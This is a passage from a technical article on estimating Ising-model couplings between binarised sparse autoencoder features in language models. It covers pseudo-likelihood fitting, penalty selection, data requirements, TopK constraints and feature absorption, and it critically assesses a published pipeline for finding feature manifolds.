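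$$P(s_i \mid \text{all other features}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big\{-2s_i\big(h_i + \sum_{j\neq i} J_{ij}s_j\big)\big\}}.$$

This is logistic regression, the usual method for predicting a yes/no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. The outcome is whether feature $i$ fires, the inputs are the other features, the intercept is $2h_i$ and the slopes are $2J_{ij}$. The pseudo-likelihood is the product of these conditional probabilities over all features and tokens. For the chain, the regression that predicts A from B and C should give a slope of 2 for B and 0 for C.

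The method works because of an exact identity in the model:

$$\langle s_i s_j\rangle = \Big\langle s_j \tanh\Big(h_i + \sum_{k\neq i}J_{ik}s_k\Big)\Big\rangle.$$

Pseudo-likelihood averages the right-hand side over the observed tokens, whereas maximum likelihood would average it over all the model's patterns. If the firings follow an Ising model, the true parameters come closer to satisfying the resulting equations as the number of tokens grows. Bae and colleagues warn that this substitution can fail when the sample misses whole regions of patterns. For an SAE, those regions might correspond to kinds of text missing from the corpus.

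With a limited sample, a model fitted by pseudo-likelihood may not reproduce the firing rates and co-activations in the data. Armanetti, Cecchetti and colleagues (2026) call the estimator "non-consistent" for this reason in *Inverse generalized spin models of answers to questionnaires*. The term usually means that estimates don't approach the true values even with unlimited data, but pseudo-likelihood estimates do approach them if the model is correct. It is still worth simulating patterns from a fitted model and comparing their firing rates and co-activations with the measured ones.

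### Choosing which couplings to keep

Without further constraints, sampling noise makes nearly every estimated coupling differ from zero. An L1 penalty, also known as the lasso, removes most of this noise. For each feature, one minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln P\big(s_i^{(n)} \mid s_{\setminus i}^{(n)}\big) + \rho\sum_{j\neq i}|J_{ij}|,$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens, $s_{\setminus i}$ stands for all features except $i$, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. A coupling stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero improves the average log-likelihood faster than $\rho$. The penalty also shrinks the couplings that survive, so their sizes are biased towards zero.

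Each pair of features $i$ and $j$ gets two coupling estimates, one from the regression that predicts $i$ and one from the regression that predicts $j$. An Ising model has one coupling per pair, so the estimates have to be combined. The AND rule keeps a link only if both estimates are nonzero, while the OR rule keeps it if at least one is. The final coupling is usually the average of the two estimates.

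The extended Bayesian information criterion (EBIC) offers a way to choose $\rho$. For the regression that predicts feature $i$, it is

$$\mathrm{EBIC}_\gamma = -2\ell_i + m_i\ln N + 2\gamma\,m_i\ln(c-1),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the log-likelihood of the regression and $m_i$ is the number of features with nonzero couplings to $i$. The second term charges for each link. The third raises the charge when there are many candidates, because a larger search finds more good-looking links by chance. One fits the regression at a range of penalties and keeps the fit with the lowest score.

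With 512 features, a million tokens and $\gamma = 0.5$, each extra link adds a penalty of $13.8 + 6.2$, or about 20 points, so it must raise twice the log-likelihood by at least that much to be included. In the earlier example, two features each fire 10,000 times in a million tokens, so we would expect 100 joint firings by chance. Ignoring the other features, the pair gets a positive link if it fires together about 148 times or more, and a negative link if it does so 59 times or fewer.

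For rarer features, the fit may lack a negative coupling because the corpus is too small to establish exclusion. If two features each fire on one token in 512 and never coincide in a million tokens, adding a link between them raises twice the log-likelihood by only about 8. The criterion therefore rejects the link, even though a million tokens could not show stronger exclusion. The corpus would need almost three million tokens without a coincidence for the criterion to accept it.

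### Goodfire's recipe and its model

Bhalla and colleagues estimate couplings and turn them into candidate groups as follows:

1. They run the SAE on the data and reduce each code to on or off.
2. They fit the fields and couplings by maximising the pseudo-likelihood with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature of the objective.
3. During the optimisation, they set $J = (W + W^\top)/2$, where $W$ is the matrix of unconstrained weights, so each pair has a single coupling from the start.
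4. They choose the strength of regularisation by EBIC with $\gamma = 0.5$.
5. They ignore the signs of the couplings, apply a community detection algorithm to find tightly linked groups, and check each group for low-dimensional structure.

For step 4 they cite IsingFit, a software package for the statistical language R that van Borkulo, Borsboom and colleagues (2014) introduced in *A new method for constructing networks from binary data*. Its main purpose was to find networks of psychological symptoms, such as 27 symptoms of depression reported by 1,108 people. The two procedures differ in several ways:

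| | IsingFit | Goodfire's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Regressions | one at a time | all together |
| Two estimates per pair | combined afterwards by the AND or OR rule | replaced by one shared coupling |
| Penalty | L1, chosen separately for each variable | type not named |
| EBIC setting | $\gamma = 0.25$ in the main tests | $\gamma = 0.5$ |

The joint fit uses both regressions to estimate each coupling, but anyone reproducing it has to decide how to handle the L1 penalty and how to apply EBIC. The L1 penalty has a corner at zero, which standard L-BFGS doesn't handle. A smooth penalty avoids the corner but leaves almost no couplings at exactly zero, and EBIC depends on the number of nonzero couplings. EBIC can be applied to each regression or to their sum. The sum counts the evidence for a link twice, once from each feature's regression, so EBIC's same 20-point penalty is only about half as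 strict.

Van Borkulo and colleagues tested IsingFit on simulated networks of 10 to 100 variables, with 100 to 2,000 observations. With at least 500 observations, the estimated and true couplings had an average correlation of 0.88. Across all conditions, the method correctly left out 99% of absent links but found only 46% of real ones, mostly because the penalty removed weak links. Using the OR rule and setting $\gamma$ to zero raised the share of real links found to 58% and lowered the share of absent links left out to 96%. The method did much worse on the densest random networks of 100 variables, with a correlation of 0.22 even at 2,000 observations.

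These tests are only limited evidence that the method works on SAE features. Every simulated link was positive, so the tests don't measure how well the method finds mutual exclusion. Also, an error rate that looks small in a network of 30 variables can matter in a larger one. If the method wrongly kept 1% of absent links among the 130,816 pairs of 512 features, it would report about 1,300 false links.

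Significance tests are another way to choose links, and they face the same problem of scale. *Correcting for selection bias after conditioning on a sum score in the Ising model* compares IsingFit with two such approaches. One keeps a link only if it is significant at the 1% level in both regressions. The other fits all the couplings together, removes those that aren't significant at that level, and refits the rest.

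### Other ways to estimate couplings

Pseudo-likelihood is a compromise between speed and accuracy, and other estimators make different compromises.

| Estimator | Main computation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field inversion | invert one $c \times c$ matrix | poor for strong couplings and rare features |
| Pseudo-likelihood | fit $c$ logistic regressions | approaches the truth with enough data if the model is correct |
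| Persistent contrastive divergence | simulate new patterns at every step | matches the measured averages up to sampling noise |
| Minimax entropy on a tree | find the best tree from pairwise counts | exact for a tree, but omits all other links |

Mean-field inversion takes the covariance matrix $C$ of the on/off data and sets $J_{ij} = -(C^{-1})_{ij}$. It needs only firing rates and joint rates, and inverting a matrix for 512 features takes a fraction of a second. In the three-feature chain, it correctly finds no coupling between A and C but gives 1.81 for the other two couplings, whose true value is 1.

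Mean-field inversion is less accurate for rare features. For the two pairs in the earlier worked example, the formula gives +5.0 for the attracted pair and −0.24 for the mutually exclusive pair, while the correct two-feature couplings are +0.86 and −0.75. It thus understates exclusion between rare features, as the phi coefficient does. For a TopK SAE that always has exactly $k$ active features, the full covariance matrix cannot be inverted without regularisation.

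Persistent contrastive divergence uses the full likelihood but estimates the model's averages by simulation. Armanetti and colleagues used it to fit the Ising model and two extensions to questionnaires with 12 to 50 questions and several possible answers to each. They first found the pseudo-likelihood solution and used it as a good starting point for this slower method. They then simulated sets of answers by repeatedly redrawing one answer given all the others, compared the simulated averages with the real ones, and adjusted the parameters. The simulation is persistent because it continues from the previous simulated answers after each adjustment, which saves the time needed to reach typical ones. They also periodically restarted the simulations from real answers.

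The full procedure gave different parameters from the pseudo-likelihood fits, but the results were qualitatively similar. Armanetti and colleagues excluded three questionnaires for which their largest model had more parameters than there were respondents. The pseudo-likelihood fit, which they ran without a penalty, also failed to converge on these questionnaires. In such cases, they suggest either adding a penalty or dividing the questions into weakly correlated blocks, fitting each block separately, and using the results as a starting point for fitting all the questions together. Dividing a large set of SAE features in the same way could make the fitting more manageable.

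Minimax-entropy models simplify the problem by keeping only a small number of pairs. Each possible set of pairs has a maximum-entropy model that matches the co-activations of those pairs, and the method looks for the set whose model has the lowest entropy. That model also fits the firing patterns best, because the entropy of a model that matches these averages equals minus its average log-likelihood on the data.

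If the links form a tree, a network without loops, the calculation is exact:

$$S_{\text{tree}} = \sum_i S_i - \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{tree}} I_{ij}.$$

Here $S_i$ is the entropy of feature $i$ alone, and $I_{ij}$ is the mutual information between $i$ and $j$, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The best tree has the largest total mutual information, a result Chow and Liu published in 1968. Each coupling in the tree is a quarter of the pair's log odds ratio. In the chain, mutual information is 0.33 for A and B, 0.33 for B and C, and 0.18 for A and C, so the method keeps the two correct links.

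But a tree of 512 features has only 511 links. Seven mutually exclusive weekday features have 21 negative couplings between them, and a tree can include at most six. The calculation remains exact for some sparse networks with loops, such as those where repeatedly removing a feature with at most two remaining neighbours eventually removes every feature. Even four mutually exclusive features fail this condition, because each has three neighbours. These models are better suited to finding the strongest connections in a large network than to recovering every exclusion within a group.

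### The precedent in the retina

Neuroscientists had already used the Ising model on a similar problem, in which neurons either fire or stay silent during a short interval. In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (2006), Schneidman, Berry and colleagues studied groups of about ten retinal cells. Ten cells have only 1,024 possible firing patterns, few enough to compare the model directly with the measured frequencies. Pairwise couplings accounted for most of the correlated structure.

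Tkačik, Schneidman and colleagues (2006) extended the work to 40 cells in *Ising models for networks of real neurons*. They showed a salamander retina a 26-second film 145 times and divided the recording into 20-millisecond intervals. This gave 189,950 samples, equivalent to about 70,000 independent ones after allowing for correlations over time. They could solve the model exactly for only about 20 cells, so they estimated its averages by simulation and adjusted the couplings until the averages matched the data.

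They then tested the model on quantities they hadn't fitted. It overestimated the significant three-cell correlations by about 7%. It predicted that all 40 cells would be silent 50.2% of the time, compared with 55.0% in the recording. The errors are small for a model with no three-way terms, and a model of independent cells did much worse at predicting how many cells would fire together.

Tkačik and colleagues also compared couplings fitted to 20 cells with those fitted to all 40. The fields changed substantially, but the couplings hardly did. This is surprising, because an unobserved cell that influences two others should create an apparent link between them. They calculated that leaving out cell $n$ changes the coupling between $i$ and $j$ by roughly

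$$(1-\omega^2)\,J_{in}J_{jn},$$

where $\omega$ is close to −1 when cell $n$ rarely fires. The cells fired in only about 2.4% of intervals, so the change was small. They suggest that rare firing also explains why three-way terms contributed so little.

SAE features fire even less often, at about 0.2% in the SAE described earlier. This seems to favour a pairwise model, but the approximation also requires weak couplings. In the earlier medical example, the topic feature is active on only 5% of tokens, but its links to the other two features are far too strong for the approximation to hold, so omitting it creates an apparent coupling of 0.86 between those two.

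### How much text the fit needs

The most useful theoretical guide to sample size comes from Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty (2010), in *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression*. They proved that separate penalised regressions recover the correct links with high probability if the number of independent samples is at least of order

$$d^3\log c,$$

where $d$ is the largest number of neighbours of any feature. The true couplings must also exceed a threshold of order $\sqrt{d\log c/N}$, and features outside a neighbourhood must not be too easy to predict from those inside it.

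The number of neighbours matters much more in this formula than the total number of features does. Going from 512 features to 32,768 increases $\log c$ by only two-thirds. If seven weekday features all exclude one another, each has six neighbours and $d^3$ is 216. If the 23 features in Goodfire's rhyme group were all linked, each would have 22 neighbours and $d^3$ would be 10,648, about 49 times larger.

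The formula leaves out a constant that depends on how much information each sample gives about the couplings, and this constant is much worse for rare features. A 0/1 variable has a variance of 0.25 if it is on half the time, and about 0.002 if it is on once in 512 tokens. Most tokens therefore give almost no information about a typical SAE feature. Dependence between neighbouring tokens reduces the effective sample size further.

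The retina study had about 85 effective samples for each of its 820 parameters. A fit with 512 features and a million samples has fewer than eight for each of its 131,328 parameters. For all 32,768 features, even the 500 million tokens that Bhalla and colleagues used to train their SAEs would provide less than one sample per parameter. The L1 penalty can make up for the shortage of samples only if most of the true couplings are zero. An analyst can instead fit the model to a few hundred selected features, but any feature left out may create false couplings between the rest.

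## Where the fit goes wrong, and how that shows

An optimiser will produce a full table of couplings even when the data don't determine them, so analysts have to look for signs of a bad fit. Some signs come from the size of the SAE and the amount of text, some from the SAE's rule for which features fire, and some from the features themselves.

### Too many couplings to fit at once

An SAE with 32,768 features has about 537 million possible couplings. In 32-bit numbers, the weight matrix in Goodfire's recipe takes up 4.3 gigabytes. L-BFGS also stores past steps and gradients, and keeping ten of each takes another 86 gigabytes. That is a lot of memory but still feasible, and fitting one regression at a time avoids most of it. The shortage of data described earlier is harder to solve.

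Bhalla and colleagues applied the recipe to an SAE of this size. They do not state how many of its features they included in the fit, how they chose them or how much text they used, and Goodfire's summary of the pipeline doesn't either. Each coupling is conditional on the other features in the model, and readers can't tell which features those were.

Screening the pairs first can reduce the problem. *Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs*, a forum post, describes doing this for an SAE with about 131,000 features at layer 10 of Google's Gemma 2 27B. The method keeps only the most strongly correlated candidates for each feature, runs a lasso regression on them, and combines the regressions by the AND rule. The regressions are linear and use activation strengths, so the result approximates a network of direct dependence but isn't an Ising model.

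Even after screening, a link's appearance in a single run was almost no evidence that it was real. Over 30 random samples of text, 204,609 links appeared at least once, compared with 196,273 expected by chance based on shuffled data. Requiring a link to appear in at least two samples left 57,047, with about 1,981 expected by chance. Only 302 links appeared in all 30 samples. Requiring links to recur therefore removes most of the noise, but a link can also recur because the screening step introduces the same error every time.

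Screening by correlation can remove real couplings. In the earlier chain of three features, A and C had a correlation of 0.58 because both were linked to B. We calculate that adding a direct coupling of −0.66 between A and C makes their correlation zero. The screen would then discard the pair, although A and C strongly exclude each other once B is known. Features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" could behave like this if both are more likely to be active in texts about schedules, but each makes the other less likely within those texts. Screening also tends to discard pairs of rare features that exclude each other, because their correlation is always close to zero.

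The alternative is to fit only a few hundred chosen features. Summing the Ising model over both states of an omitted feature $n$ gives the exact change in the coupling between $i$ and $j$:

$$\Delta J_{ij} = \frac14\ln\frac{\cosh(b+J_{in}+J_{jn})\,\cosh(b-J_{in}-J_{jn})}{\cosh(b+J_{in}-J_{jn})\,\cosh(b-J_{in}+J_{jn})},$$

where $b$ is the field of $n$ plus the influence of all features other than $i$ and $j$. Suppose the omitted feature fires on one token in 512 when $i$ and $j$ are silent, and has the same coupling to both. Our calculation gives these false couplings:

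| Coupling of the omitted feature to $i$ and $j$ | False coupling between $i$ and $j$ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 1.15 |

Omitting one strong neighbour can create a spurious coupling as large as any real one, whereas omitting weakly linked features does little harm, even if there are enough of them to matter in other ways. An analyst studying a particular concept should therefore include the strongest neighbours of its features, then refit the model with a different set of additional features. If a coupling changes substantially, it probably depends on what the model left out.

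### Exclusion between rare features

Suppose seven day-of-week features fire on 0.5% of tokens in total, split equally among them. Each then fires on one token in 1,400, and two independent features with that rate would fire together about once in 2 million tokens. The table compares a pair of these features with an average pair in the 32,768-feature SAE. The last row uses the earlier EBIC settings, with 512 features in the model and $\gamma = 0.5$.

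| | Average pair | Two weekday features |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate of each feature | 1 in 512 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Chance coincidences per million tokens | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Probability of none in a million tokens | 2% | 60% |
| Tokens without a coincidence needed for a negative link | 2.8 million | 23 million |

A million tokens are too few to distinguish two weekday features that perfectly exclude each other from two features that are unrelated, so the penalised fit gives both pairs a coupling of zero. A sign of this problem is a table with many positive couplings and hardly any negative ones, in which more negative ones appear each time the corpus grows.

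Pooling the evidence across a group reduces the amount of text required. Seven features form 21 pairs, so if they were all independent, we would expect about 11 coincidences per million tokens. The probability of seeing none would be about 0.00002. But the analyst has to choose the group using other evidence, such as the features' labels or decoder directions, because the absence of coincidences proves nothing if the features were selected for it.

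Another option is to use text in which the concept is common. In 1,000 tokens that are all names of days, each weekday feature should fire about 143 times, and two independent features would coincide about 20 times. The analyst must choose these tokens by their words, not by whether the features fire. Selecting only tokens on which at least one of two features is active makes unrelated features appear to exclude each other, because it removes every token on which both are inactive. Two independent features as rare as the weekday features would both be active on only one selected token in 2,800.

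All these figures assume that tokens are independent, which they aren't. Bhalla and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations collected from sequences of 4,096 tokens. At that length, a million tokens make only 244 sequences. If 5% of these are about medicine, the sample contains about 12 medical texts, no matter how many medical tokens they provide.

A standard approximation shows how much this matters for a firing rate. If each sequence has $m$ tokens and the firings of a feature on two tokens in the same sequence have an average correlation of $r$, then $N$ tokens are worth about

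$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent ones. With $m = 4{,}096$ and $r = 0.01$, a million tokens are worth about 24,000. Features for long-lasting properties, such as a document's language, will have much larger correlations than features for single words.

EBIC counts every token as independent, but tokens from the same document are correlated, so it will accept too many links. Sampling a few tokens from each of many documents helps. An analyst can measure the remaining uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole documents with replacement and refitting the model. This will show whether a coupling's size or sign depends on a handful of documents.

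### When exactly $k$ features fire

A TopK SAE creates a problem that more text cannot solve. If exactly $k$ of its $c$ features fire on every token, the sum of the on/off values is a constant:

$$M = \sum_i s_i = 2k-c.$$

The following derivation is our own. Choose any number $a_i$ for each feature and add $a_i + a_j$ to the coupling between every pair. The extra term in the exponent of the Ising model is

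$$\sum_{i<j}(a_i+a_j)s_is_j = \sum_i a_i s_i\sum_{j\ne i}s_j = \sum_i a_i s_i(M-s_i) = M\sum_i a_is_i-\sum_i a_i.$$

The last step uses $s_i^2=1$. The final sum is a constant, so it changes only $Z$, and subtracting $Ma_i$ from each field cancels the rest. The new couplings and fields therefore give every allowed pattern exactly the same probability as the old ones.

The data cannot determine the sign of a coupling. Setting every $a_i$ to 0.5 adds 1 to every coupling, while setting it to −0.5 subtracts 1, and both versions fit any amount of text equally well. But Bhalla and colleagues use the signs to distinguish features that jointly span a manifold from features that divide it into patches.

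Some comparisons between couplings do survive. For four different features, the combination

$$J_{ij}+J_{lm}-J_{im}-J_{lj}$$

doesn't change, because every $a$ cancels. It measures whether the pairings $i$ with $j$ and $l$ with $m$ are favoured over $i$ with $m$ and $l$ with $j$. An analyst can also adopt a convention, such as requiring each feature's couplings to average zero. A positive coupling then means that two features attract each other more than their other couplings would suggest.

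The fixed total also breaks the separate regressions. If $k$ other features are active, feature $i$ must be off, and if only $k-1$ are active, it must be on. The other features therefore predict it perfectly. To see what happens to the fit, set every coupling to $-t$ and every field to $tM$. The input to the regression becomes

$$h_i+\sum_{j\ne i}J_{ij}s_j = tM-t(M-s_i)=ts_i,$$

and the probability of the correct state is $1/(1+e^{-2t})$. It approaches 1 as $t$ grows, so an unpenalised fit never reaches a best value. Meanwhile, the actual distribution over allowed patterns stays the same for every $t$. In practice, the couplings drift downwards for as long as the optimiser runs.

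A penalty stops the drift, but it also influences which of the equivalent answers the analyst gets. In a large SAE, an L1 penalty mostly blocks the drift because 32,767 couplings in each regression would have to change together. A quadratic penalty increases very little when many couplings each change slightly, so it always allows some drift.

Exact TopK also breaks conditional independence, because it violates the earlier condition that every pattern must be possible. Suppose we know the states of all features except $i$ and $j$, and $k-1$ of those known features are active. Exactly one of $i$ and $j$ must then fire, so they are perfectly dependent even if their coupling is zero. Bhalla and colleagues cite the fixed number of active features as a reason not to use a Gaussian model, but it also undermines the Ising model they use instead.

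Chauhan and Panageas (2025), in *Learning the Inverse Temperature of Ising Models under Hard Constraints*, study Ising models with forbidden patterns. They call a variable flippable if changing it alone produces another allowed pattern. If a variable isn't flippable, its value has a conditional probability of 1, so it drops out of the pseudo-likelihood. They prove that, under certain conditions, the flippable variables are enough to estimate the overall strength of the interactions from one sample. They estimate only this number and assume that the network is already known. Their proof also depends on a typical sample having many flippable variables.

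Under exact TopK, no feature is flippable, since switching one on or off always changes the total. It follows that a pseudo-likelihood that respects the constraint contains no terms at all. A possible remedy is to compare patterns in which two features trade places. If $i$ is on and $j$ is off, the ratio between the probability of this pattern and that of the swapped one is

$$\exp\Big\{2\Big[h_i-h_j+\sum_{l\ne i,j}(J_{il}-J_{jl})s_l\Big]\Big\}.$$

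Fitting these ratios would use only information in the data. Each token allows about 2.1 million such swaps in the 32,768-feature SAE, so a practical fit would have to sample them. We are suggesting this method ourselves, and nobody appears to have tested it on SAE features.

A simpler way to avoid the problem is to make sure the number of active features varies between tokens. It varies in an L1 or JumpReLU SAE because each feature has its own threshold. A BatchTopK SAE normally uses a fixed threshold after training, so the number varies there too. With a TopK SAE, the analyst can restrict the fit to a subset of the features, because the number active within the subset varies. Ignoring weak activations also helps. Counting the active features on each token shows whether the total varies enough.

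How much the constraint distorts the couplings depends on $k$. If all features are otherwise alike, two of them fire together

$$\frac{(k-1)c}{k(c-1)}$$

times as often as chance predicts. For 64 active features out of 32,768, the rate is only 1.6% below chance. For 3 out of 512, the smallest number in Bhalla and colleagues' synthetic tests, it is 33% below. Those tests used TopK SAEs, while the search for groups in Llama used a BatchTopK one. The synthetic results therefore come from the setting in which couplings are hardest to interpret, and they may not carry over directly to the language model.

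### What on/off codes leave out

Reducing activations to on or off discards information that may define the manifold. Suppose two features represent a position $\theta$ on a circle with activations of $1+\cos\theta$ and $1+\sin\theta$. Both are active at nearly every point, and their strengths together determine $\theta$. The binarised codes record only that the two features fire together. Two features for words that always occur in the same phrase would look the same and receive the same positive coupling.

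Magnitudes can also affect which tokens count as active. Bhalla and colleagues count any activation above zero when they fit the Ising model, but they ignore the weakest tenth of each feature's nonzero activations when they measure how many features represent a synthetic manifold. A similar filter would be useful for the Ising fit, because a barely active feature may contribute almost nothing to the reconstruction.

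Analysts can fit the model at several activation thresholds and compare the results. A coupling that disappears when the threshold rises slightly probably depends on faint activations. A coupling that changes sign may show that two features exclude each other only when strong, as features covering neighbouring patches of a manifold would if the patches overlap at their edges. Analysts can also give each feature three states (off, weak and strong), which keeps some of the magnitude but requires four parameters per pair instead of one. Because data are already scarce, the three-state model is probably practical only for small groups of features.

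### Hidden causes and the limits of pairwise models

Bhalla and colleagues describe the Ising model as removing indirect correlations by construction. This is true only if the cause of the correlation is one of the fitted features and the model describes its effects correctly. A document's subject, its language and whether it contains code can each influence many features at once. A single hidden cause that drives 20 features can create 190 false couplings, one for each pair.

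Having a feature for the common cause may not be enough to remove a false coupling. In the earlier medical example, two features each fire on a fifth of the 50,000 medical tokens, independently of each other, and never elsewhere. Suppose the SAE has a "medicine" feature that fires on only 80% of those tokens. When it is active, the coupling between the other two is correctly zero. But on the 960,000 tokens where it is silent, they fire 2,000 times each and 400 times together. A quarter of their log odds ratio on these tokens is 1.25, higher than the 0.86 they had before we considered the medicine feature.

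Hidden causes also produce patterns that no set of pairwise couplings can describe. Add a third feature that behaves like the first two and omit the medicine feature from the model. If one of the three fires, the text must be medical, so the other two are independent. If it is silent, their coupling is 0.91. The Ising model has to use one value for both cases, and fitting it to the exact rates gives 0.67. We calculated the patterns it predicts per million tokens:

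| Number of the three features active | Actual tokens | Pairwise model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 975,600 | 974,780 |
| One | 19,200 | 21,660 |
| Two | 4,800 | 2,340 |
| Three | 400 | 1,220 |

The model matches every firing rate and every pairwise co-activation, but predicts three times too many tokens on which all three features fire. Comparing triple co-activations with the model's predictions can reveal a hidden cause that pairwise checks would miss. The comparison can't identify the cause, and other three-way dependencies could produce the same error.

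If the cause is known, analysts can include it in the regressions. For example, they can give each feature a separate field for each type of document, so that features common in code don't become linked just because the corpus includes code. Fitting the model separately to each type is a stricter check, because it also shows whether the couplings differ between types. Neither method corrects for unrecorded causes.

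A pairwise model may also fit a small group well and fail on a large one. Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2009) found in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems* that a good fit to a small population is little evidence of a good fit to a large one unless the small population has at least about one active neuron per time interval. In populations below that size, three neurons rarely fire together, so a pairwise model is unlikely to fit badly.

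The 40 retinal cells described earlier are close to this point, with an average of 0.96 active per interval. For SAE features that each fire on one token in 512, the crossover comes at about 512 features. A successful fit to 100 such features would therefore be weak evidence that pairwise couplings are enough for all 32,768, of which 64 are active at a time. Features from a single concept can reach the crossover with fewer features if the text mentions the concept often. Analysts can check whether the errors in triple co-activations grow as they include more features.

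### Features that hide or mix concepts

Even a perfect Ising fit only describes the features the SAE has learned. If those features don't match the concepts in the model, the fitted couplings can be misleading.

One common fault is absorption, which can occur when a specific concept always implies a broader one. Every token about dogs is also about animals, so a faithful code would activate both features. But the SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by adding the animal direction to the "dog" feature and keeping the "animal" feature inactive on dog tokens. If the two concepts have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1 each, their separate activations add up to 2, while a single feature for their sum needs an activation of only 1.41. The "animal" feature then means "animal other than a dog", though its label may not mention the exception.

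Absorption can reverse the sign of a coupling. Suppose a million tokens include 10,000 about animals, of which 2,000 are about dogs. The following values are a quarter of the log odds ratio, after adding 0.5 to each count:

| | Tokens with "animal" active | Tokens with "dog" active | Both active | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful features | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | +3.28 |
| Complete absorption | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0 | −0.87 |

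The negative coupling correctly describes the learned features but misrepresents how the two concepts relate. It could also lead an analyst to conclude that "dog" and "animal" cover separate patches of a manifold. Their decoder directions may not distinguish absorption from this case, since both an absorbed feature and a neighbouring patch can have a positive cosine. A better test is to train a linear detector for animals. If absorption has occurred, the detector should respond to dog tokens even though the "animal" feature is inactive. On a temperature curve, by contrast, a detector for cold weather shouldn't respond that way to hot weather at the other end.

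The SAE may also merge two concepts that often occur together. If it has a "red circle" feature that replaces the separate "red" and "circle" features whenever both apply, no two of the three features will ever fire together. Two concepts that are independent in the text then appear as three mutually exclusive features.

Theory gives some reason to think that SAEs can avoid these faults. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) model each activation as a sparse, non-negative combination of unknown features. They prove that, under specific conditions, their training method recovers all the features. The method adjusts the offset in each feature's pre-activation to control how often the feature fires.

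Such a guarantee needs some limit on co-occurrence. If two concepts always appear together in the same proportion, the data contain only their combined direction, and no training method could separate them. Chen and colleagues' proof applies only to their own method and statistical model, so it doesn't guarantee that an ordinary L1 or TopK SAE will recover the features of a language model.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, got much less encouraging results from a controlled experiment. He created data from 256 known directions in a 64-dimensional space, with the features grouped into 128 pairs. In some pairs, one feature could fire only when the other did, like "dog" and "animal". He varied the share of such pairs from none to all, and trained 200 L1 SAEs with different starting values across ten combinations of this share, the sparsity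 penalty and the number of learned features.

The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but none of the 200 SAEs recovered all the true features. Full recovery required a separate learned direction for each true feature, with a cosine of at least 0.95 between the two. In the best combination, an average of only 3.6% of the true features had such a match.

The SAEs learned directions spread out among the true ones and used far too many of them at once. With half the pairs dependent and the penalty that gave the best alignment among SAEs with 256 features, about 115 learned features were active on a typical sample, compared with about 6 true ones. This count includes extremely faint activations, so it also shows how much an on/off code can depend on the threshold. Merging, which the experiment was designed to detect, didn't cause the poor fit. No learned feature met Plascencia's definition of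 a merger, and the share of dependent pairs made little difference.

Plascencia doubled the number of training updates for one combination and saw almost no change. He then trained another 3,300 SAEs with small random batches, the usual method in practice, and again found no full recovery and no mergers. Doubling the number of learned features raised the average share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6% at the same penalty and share of dependent pairs.

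For an Ising fit, this kind of mixing would be worse than a few isolated mergers. If two learned features both respond to the same true feature, they can fire together even though they have different labels and respond mainly to other concepts. Their coupling would then reflect how the SAE divided the space, and collecting more text would only make the estimate of it more precise.

The experiment used plain L1 SAEs, one fixed set of true directions and artificial data, so it doesn't show how often this happens in a language model. Other designs may do better, since JumpReLU and TopK avoid the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes in activations. But the experiment does show that good reconstruction is not evidence of correct features. For their main experiments, Bhalla and colleagues used only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, a test that Plascencia's SAEs could pass without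 recovering the true features. Fitting couplings to SAEs with different designs, widths and starting values is a more useful safeguard, although SAEs trained in similar ways may share the same faults.

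## Grouping features by their couplings and reading the shape they encode

A fitted Ising model gives one coupling for each pair of features, but a concept that lies on a manifold usually involves more than two features. To find all the features involved, an analyst groups features by their couplings and then works out what shape each group describes. The expected couplings within a group depend on how the SAE has divided the manifold among its features.

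### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three possibilities. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a manifold with embedding dimension $k$. An SAE captures $\mathcal{M}$ at precision $\varepsilon$ if there is one fixed set $S^*$ of at most $k$ features such that

$$\Big\|x-\sum_{i\in S^*}z_i(x)\,d_i\Big\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }x\in\mathcal{M}.$$

The same few features then represent every value of the concept, and their activation strengths show which value it is. Under shattering, each feature fires on its own patch of the manifold and the patches barely overlap, so a larger manifold needs more features even if its dimension stays the same. Under dilution, several features fire at each point, and the set of active features changes gradually along the manifold. No group of $k$ features accounts for the whole manifold, and the total number of features is often about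 ten times $k$.

These definitions predict different couplings. Captured features switch on together when the concept appears, so their couplings should be positive. Shattered features replace one another, so theirs should be negative. Diluted features attract each other where their patches overlap and exclude each other where they don't, which gives a mixture. Bhalla and colleagues summarise the pattern in a group $G$ by its signed cohesion, the average sign of its couplings:

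$$\rho(G)=\frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}}\sum_{\substack{a,b\in G\\ a<b}}\operatorname{sign}(J_{ab}).$$

| Regime | Number of features | Signed cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | about $k$ | at least $\tau$ |
| Shattering | much more than $k$ | at most $-\tau$ |
| Dilution | much more than $k$ | between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ |

They don't fix the threshold $\tau$, which can take any value above 0 and up to 1. A coupling of exactly zero adds nothing to the sum. If a penalised fit has too little text to establish exclusion, a shattered group therefore has a cohesion near zero and looks diluted.

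### Twelve features around a circle

Suppose a circular concept appears on 0.5% of tokens, with its values spread evenly, and each of twelve features covers an arc of 30 degrees. If the arcs don't overlap, exactly one feature fires on each of these tokens. The two features in each of the 66 pairs exclude each other, so the cohesion is −1.

This changes considerably if each arc widens to 35 degrees, so that neighbours overlap slightly. Neighbouring features then fire together on one in 72 of the concept's tokens. That is about 290 times the rate expected by chance, because features this rare would almost never coincide if they fired independently. We calculate a coupling of +1.59 between neighbours. The group now has 12 positive and 54 negative couplings, and its cohesion is −0.64. It counts as shattered if $\tau$ is 0.5 and as diluted if $\tau$ is 0.7.

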